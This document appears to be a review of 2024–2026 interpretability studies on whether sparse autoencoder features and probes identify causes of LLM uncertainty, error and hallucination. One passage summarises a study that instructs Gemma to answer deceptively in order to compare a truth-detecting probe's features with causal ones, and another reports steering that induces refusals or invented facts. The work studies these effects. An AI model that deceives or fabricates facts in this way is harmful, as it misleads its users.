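*What Do Sparse Autoencoder Feature Discovery Scores Identify?* (Guo, Li and Chen, 2026) proves that observed activations and outputs are generally not enough to determine the effect of an intervention. Two models could behave identically on every observed prompt and still respond differently when an edit moves the hidden state in a direction those prompts don't cover. In a simpler example, two entries of a hidden state always have the same value, but the output depends only on the second. A probe given the first entry predicts the output perfectly, even though changing that entry alone doesn't change the output.

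Guo and colleagues then tested four models, from GPT-2 to Llama-3.1-8B, on tasks such as naming capitals and simple arithmetic. Their probes predicted the log-probability of an answer instead of its correctness. When suppressing a single feature had any effect, the gradient correctly predicted whether the log-probability would rise or fall in 91% to 97% of cases, depending on the model, and the probe in 17% to 35%. The probe's figures look worse than guessing because Guo and colleagues count a prediction of no change as wrong, and many features were active only at tokens the probe didn't use. The gradient is only a local estimate, and it was badly off for most features when they steered by five times a feature's highest observed activation.

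An example from Guo and colleagues shows that a feature's rank can be a misleading guide to its effect. Gemma-2-9B gave "Turkish" a probability of 0.349 as the continuation of "In Turkey, people commonly speak". Suppressing the feature that ranked first in a statistical search hardly changed that probability, while suppressing the one that ranked 23rd raised it to 0.403. They picked the example after seeing their results, so it doesn't show how common the problem is.

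### Features that a probe uses and the model does not

In *Decodability is Not Causality*, Tiwari, Davis and colleagues (2026) compared the two kinds of importance for a probe that detects whether a statement is true. They gave Gemma-2-9B-Instruct factual statements, told it to answer deceptively, and recorded whether it wrote "True" or "False". They ranked SAE features once by the size of w·d and once by how sensitive the model's preference for "True" was to each feature. The two rankings shared only 2 of their top 16 features and 22 of their top 200.

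They then suppressed features in sets of 16. This changed the answer for 13% of statements when the features ranked highly on both lists, compared with 6% when they ranked highly only for the probe and 1% when they were random. Suppressing a larger set of 54 shared features changed 27% of answers. The pattern reversed for the probe's output, which shifted by 24% when they suppressed the probe-only features and 5% when they suppressed the shared ones. In a stricter test, which used half of the statements to rank features and the other half to measure effects, the gap in changed answers narrowed to 12% for shared features and 9% for probe-only features.

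Ranking features by w·d ignores how active they are. When Tiwari and colleagues also used activations to select features, altering 16 features changed 18% of answers. The decomposition described earlier includes the activation in each contribution, so this result suggests that the features with the largest contributions to a probe's total will include more causal ones than the features whose directions are most similar to the probe's weights. Researchers still have to test which features are causal.

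Suppressing features can also change a model's answers without making them more accurate. In a sample of 800 statements, suppressing the 16 shared features changed 86 answers from "True" to "False" and only 4 from "False" to "True". The model's accuracy under the instruction to deceive was 40%, and it did not rise. The features had affected the model's preference for the word "True", so it would be wrong to say that they made the model answer incorrectly.

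### Suppressing features for uncertainty and error

Patel and colleagues ran the most relevant suppression tests, using the uncertainty, incorrectness and confounded features they had found on MMLU. From each group, they chose up to five features per layer, taking those whose activations differed most between the kinds of answers compared. They suppressed these one at a time at the last token, on the half of the questions they had used to find them. They kept a feature if suppressing it lowered average entropy without lowering accuracy, then suppressed all the kept features together on the other half.

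Changing the incorrectness features had almost no effect. Of the 137 tested in Llama-3.1-8B, 68% changed accuracy by close to zero, and the average change was −0.03 percentage points in accuracy and 0.001 in entropy. In Gemma-2-9B, 42% of the 195 features had no effect at all on accuracy, and the average change was −0.01 percentage points.

Suppressing one uncertainty feature at layer 31, the last layer of Llama, lowered accuracy by 10.2 points. The largest drop in Gemma was 8.7 points. But 63 of the 160 uncertainty features tested in Llama passed the screen, and suppressing those together lowered entropy by 0.38 with little change in accuracy.

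Confounded features are more active both when the model is uncertain and when it is wrong. Of these, 55 in Llama and 39 in Gemma passed. The table shows the effect of suppressing them together on the second half of the questions.

| Model | Suppressed | Accuracy | Entropy |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Llama-3.1-8B | Nothing | 61.91% | 0.824 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | Random features | 61.96% | 0.818 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | Confounded features | 63.01% | 0.205 |
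| Gemma-2-9B | Nothing | 67.65% | 0.529 |
| Gemma-2-9B | Random features | 67.63% | 0.528 |
| Gemma-2-9B | Confounded features | 67.85% | 0.278 |

The researchers put the random and confounded features through the same screen and used equal numbers of each in every layer, so neither screening nor the number of features explains the difference. Unlike Liu and Deng, they don't describe matching the size of the change to the hidden state, so part of the difference could arise because the confounded features were more strongly active.

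Changing the same 55 features also raised Llama's accuracy on other tests, by 0.8 points on science questions from ARC-Challenge and 0.7 points on reading questions from RACE, and lowered entropy by more than 0.45 on both. The features are therefore unlikely to affect only something peculiar to MMLU. However, all three tests are multiple-choice, so they don't show what would happen when the model writes an answer in its own words, such as a chemist's birthplace.

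### What damage to accuracy can show

Patel and colleagues call the uncertainty features "functionally essential" because suppressing some of them lowers accuracy. This shows that the model's accuracy depends on those features, but not that they represent uncertainty. For example, a feature at the last layer might help the model choose between two plausible options. It would be more active on questions where the options are close and entropy is high, and removing it would lower accuracy. Labeling it "the model is uncertain" would describe when it is active but not its function.

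The 63 features that passed the screen are better evidence of an effect on uncertainty, since suppressing them lowered entropy on new questions without much damage to accuracy. But they may work by changing how sharply the model separates its options. Telling a user "low confidence because the model noticed its own uncertainty" would assume a role for these features that the experiment didn't test.

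### Why a null result may mislead

The incorrectness features may have had no effect because the model never uses them, or because other features carry the same information. If a later layer responds when at least one of two features is active, the response disappears only when both are suppressed. Testing features one at a time would therefore make both look inert. Patel and colleagues also suppressed features only at the last token, so they would have missed any effect that a feature had already had through earlier tokens.

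Another possibility is that many of these features have no real connection with errors. As noted earlier, the selection procedure could have picked a large share of them by chance, and suppressing those features should have no effect. The result is therefore a reason not to tell users that an incorrectness feature caused an error, but it is weak evidence that errors have no internal cause of this kind.

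In *Readable but Not Controllable*, Vankadaru, Matthews and colleagues (2026) show how redundant such a signal can be. They studied hallucinations in medical question answering by four models with 7 to 8 billion parameters, using MLP neurons instead of SAE features. Their linear probes reached AUROCs of 0.77 to 0.86. Neurons chosen for how well they separated right from wrong answers outperformed random neurons only in sets of fewer than about 50. Random sets of 300 neurons did just as well as chosen sets of that size.

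They then steered the models through the selected neurons. The output changed by 0.012 on average, compared with 0.008 for random neurons, and the 95% interval for the difference included zero. Stronger steering did not make answers more or less accurate. They also tried steering along the difference between average activations for right and wrong answers, and along the main direction of variation. Targeted steering did not differ significantly from the controls in any of the 16 combinations of model and dataset.

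Some of those 16 tests could hardly have detected an effect. On one dataset, Llama-3.1-8B hallucinated in only 89 of 4,992 answers, so a test set with one fifth of the answers would contain about 18 hallucinated ones. Vankadaru and colleagues consider the null result most reliable where hallucinations were common. The null result also applies only to steering at a single layer. If many neurons across several layers carry the signal, changing a few of them in one layer may leave enough of it for the model to behave as before.

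### Lower entropy can mean overconfidence

Suppressing the 55 confounded features reduced Llama's entropy by 75% and raised its accuracy by 1.1 points, or about 77 of 7,021 questions. In Gemma, the gain was about 14 questions. Llama's entropy fell so much more than its accuracy rose that it must have become more confident about many answers that were still wrong. Patel and colleagues nevertheless describe the confounded features as detrimental to output quality.

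They report no measure of calibration, but we can calculate a minimum calibration error from their figures. If a distribution has entropy H, its largest probability is at least e^(−H), and the same bound holds for averages over questions. After suppression, the average entropy was 0.205, so the model's top answer had an average probability of at least e^(−0.205), or 0.81. Only 63% of those answers were right. The expected calibration error is at least the difference between average confidence and accuracy, so it was 0.18 or more. Before suppression, the average entropy was 0.824, which puts the average probability of the top answer between 0.44 and 0.76. That range includes the accuracy of 62%, so the model could have been well calibrated.

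In the Sydney example, the model's probabilities might go from 0.40 for Sydney and 0.35 for Canberra to 0.95 and 0.03. The model would still wrongly answer Sydney, but the user could no longer tell from the probabilities that the answer might be wrong.

Patel and colleagues' comparison of screening rules shows that entropy and accuracy are only loosely connected. When they selected every confounded feature whose suppression lowered entropy, regardless of its effect on accuracy, they suppressed 86 features in Llama. Entropy fell by 0.60, about as much as with the 55 features, but accuracy fell by 10.8 points. The 1.1-point gain therefore depends on first screening out features whose suppression hurt accuracy, and the claim that "confounded features make the model worse" can be true only of the features that passed the screen.

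### Do uncertainty and answers share circuits?

Teplica, Liu and colleagues (2025) argue in *SCIURus* that a model's uncertainty arises in the same parts of the network as its answers, which seems to conflict with Patel and colleagues' conclusion. They tested eight Llama and Gemma models of 2 to 13 billion parameters, mainly on questions that require recalling facts.

To measure uncertainty, they had each model answer every question 32 times and trained a linear probe to predict the share of correct answers. The probe used the last layer's hidden state at the end of the question, before the model had written any of its answer.

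Their first test, causal tracing, runs the same question through the model three times. In the clean run, the model receives the full question. In the corrupted run, they replace the starting vectors of the subject's name with zeros, so the model can't tell who or what the question is about. In the third run, they corrupt the name again but restore one hidden state from the clean run. If this brings back the right answer, the restored hidden state carried the information the model needed.

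If answers and uncertainty depend on the same hidden states, restoring one of those states should repair both to the same degree. Suppose corruption lowers the probability of the right answer from 0.80 to 0.10 and the probe's confidence from 0.90 to 0.30. A restoration that brings the answer's probability halfway back, to 0.45, should also bring the probe's confidence halfway back, to 0.60. Across 100 questions, this rule explained more than 60% of the variation in the answer's probability in most cases. The most important hidden states were in early layers at the subject's name and in later layers at the last token.

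They also zeroed whole attention modules and MLPs. Changes in the probe's output predicted changes in accuracy better than chance in 36 of 38 model-dataset combinations, though the median variance explained was only 33%. Removing one module often has little effect on a large model, so they also removed random groups of modules and used regression to estimate each module's effect. The results were similar.

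The studies differ in what they changed and in what they called uncertainty.

| | Patel and colleagues | Teplica and colleagues |
| --- | --- | --- |
| What they changed | Single features and selected sets of them | Whole modules or hidden states |
| Measure of uncertainty | Entropy over four options | A probe's estimate that the answer will be right |
| Confident errors | A group of their own | Mostly excluded from causal tracing |

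An MLP could write one feature that helps choose the answer and another that changes entropy. Removing the MLP would affect both, so Teplica and colleagues would find a shared location, while Patel and colleagues could still find separate features inside it. In *SCIURus*, the researchers also trained the probe to predict correctness, which favours agreement. For causal tracing, they left out questions on which the right answer had a probability of 0.05 or less, where confidence and correctness are most likely to diverge.

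Teplica and colleagues suggest that the model arrives at its confidence through a kind of introspection on its own question-answering. A simpler explanation, that the probe detects only how famous the subject is, also fits much of the evidence. Such a probe would depend on the subject's name in early layers and on the last token in later ones, as the answer does. For the chemist, their results support the claim that the model's confidence and its answer both depended on how it processed the name, but they don't show what information the model retrieved, or failed to retrieve, when it processed it.

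### Competition between features

The explanation "the model is torn between two cities" would need evidence that competing features affect the answer. *Feature Rivalry in Sparse Autoencoder Representations* (Harshavardhan, 2026) looked for such competition in Gemma-2-2B. It measured how strongly pairs of features were negatively correlated (one tends to be less active when the other is more active) on 200 uncertain questions, where the model's sampled answers varied widely, and 200 questions where they varied little. The negative correlations were significantly stronger for the uncertain questions at layers 0 and 12. The smallest p-value, about 10^(−26), exaggerates the strength of the evidence because the test treats the 44,850 pairs formed from 300 sampled features as independent observations, although each feature appears in 299 pairs.

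Harshavardhan then steered the model along the difference between the directions of two rival features, for 20 pairs. At the lowest strength, this changed the output for 20% of prompts on average, compared with 14% for a random direction. The difference direction had the larger effect for 15 of the 20 pairs.

This result weakly supports the idea that competition causes uncertainty. The difference is 3 prompts in 50, and any change in the output counted, so a change of wording would count as much as a change from one city to another. Harshavardhan steered at layer 10, where the difference in rivalry between uncertain and certain questions was not significant. The experiment also didn't measure whether the model became more or less certain. Harshavardhan's rivalry score for single prompts predicted correctness with an AUROC of 0.689, compared with 0.808 for the probability of the top token.

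### Features for known and unknown entities

The clearest candidate for an actual reason behind a model's confidence is a signal for whether it recognises the person or thing in a question. *Do I Know This Entity?* (Ferrando et al., 2024) reports SAE features that respond to known and unknown athletes, films and other entities. Steering with these features made a chat model refuse questions about entities it knew, and invent facts about unknown ones when it would otherwise have refused. The researchers found the features using SAEs trained on the base model, and suggest that chat training repurposed an existing mechanism.

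They also traced part of how these features work. Certain attention heads normally move facts about an entity to the last token, where the model uses them to answer. The features disrupt these heads' attention. If the "unfamiliar person" feature worked this way, it would change which information reaches the answer, as well as accompany missing knowledge.

In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) studied Claude 3.5 Haiku, a production model from Anthropic. According to *entity recognition feature steering in gemma 2 2b*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, they identified a circuit in which the model refuses to answer by default and "known entity" features suppress the refusal. Some hallucinations could then occur when the model recognises a name but lacks the fact, because the features still suppress the refusal.

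Together, the two studies offer a mechanism that a user could understand, in which the model answers when it recognises a name and declines when it doesn't. Telling the user that "the model did not recognise this chemist" could therefore be faithful to the model. But a model can recognise a name and still answer wrongly. The forum post describes a model that placed the Eiffel Tower in Dubai when asked in Arabic, although steering its entity features still worked. Australia is surely a familiar entity too, so a recognition signal might explain why the model answered the question about its capital, but not why it wrote "Sydney".

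Steering also doesn't show how often the mechanism contributes to ordinary errors. If adding a feature makes a model refuse, the feature can cause refusal. To show that the feature caused the model's doubt about a particular chemist, researchers would have to suppress it on that question.

### A score built from measured effects

Researchers can also reverse the usual order by measuring effects first and then asking whether they predict errors. De Varda, Pandey and colleagues did this with 13 models of 0.6 to 32 billion parameters in *Shared circuits predict whether LLMs generalize across formats in arithmetic reasoning* (2026). Median accuracy was 87% on sums written in digits, but 36% when the same sums were written in English words, 18% in Spanish and 7% in Italian.

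For each model, they compared pairs of problems such as 44 + 22 and 44 − 22, and used gradients to estimate how much each MLP unit contributed to the model's preference for its own answer to the first problem. The 1% of units with the largest average contributions on problems in digits formed the "numeric circuit". For a problem in words, they added up the contributions of those same units. This method doesn't require knowing the right answer.

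The model was almost always wrong when the total was low, and more likely to be right when it was high, though it still often failed. In Llama-3.1-8B, the total predicted correctness even after the researchers accounted for the answer's log-probability, output entropy, and two trained probes. In English, the total explained 11.0% of the variation in correctness, close to the 11.9% for entropy, but entropy did much better than the total in Spanish and Italian.

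A user could learn from such a score that the model had not used the units it uses to solve the same sum in digits. This is closer to a reason than most probe scores provide, because each unit's contribution is an estimated effect on the model's own answer, and de Varda and colleagues checked the estimates by directly replacing activations. But across problems, using the circuit is still only correlated with being right. The researchers say they have no theory of why this correlation holds, and they don't know what computation the units perform.

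### Testing one explanation

Most of the results above are averages over many answers, which can hide the effects on individual answers. Llama's 77 additional right answers could come from 77 corrections and no new mistakes, or from 400 corrections and 323 new mistakes. Likewise, if suppressing a feature lowered entropy by 0.3 on half of the questions and raised it by 0.3 on the other half, the average effect would be zero even though entropy changed on every question.

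A user who receives an explanation needs evidence about a single answer, and two of the studies come close to providing it. Teplica and colleagues traced individual questions, but they restored whole hidden states, which showed where the relevant information was but not what it was. Guo and colleagues' example about Turkish measures the effect of one feature on one prompt but doesn't test a stated reason for an error.

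Suppose a tool attributes the model's answer "Sydney" to the feature "largest cities that are not capitals". Researchers should use the label to predict, before running the test, that suppressing the feature will lower Sydney's probability relative to Canberra's. They would then suppress it on that question and examine the model's output probabilities. The probe's score can't test this attribution, because suppressing a feature at the probe's layer always changes the total by z(w·d), whatever the language model does.

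The effect would also have to be larger than that of other features active on the same question when researchers scale each change to the same size. If suppressing the feature lowered Sydney's probability from 0.40 to 0.30, but half of the control features had the same effect, there would be no reason to single out this one. The result should also hold when researchers reword the question, because the feature may affect only one phrasing. If suppressing the feature changed nothing, they would have to suppress its likely duplicates too before rejecting the explanation.

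Claims about uncertainty and error need different evidence. If unfamiliarity made the model unsure of the chemist's birthplace, suppressing the unfamiliarity feature should lower the entropy, even if the model then confidently names the wrong town. Suppression can't test whether the model was wrong because it lacked the fact, since it adds no knowledge. Researchers could instead supply the birthplace, for example by inserting a hidden state from a prompt that states it, and check whether the model then answers correctly. They would also need to supply an equally specific birthplace for someone else, to check that this doesn't have the same effect.
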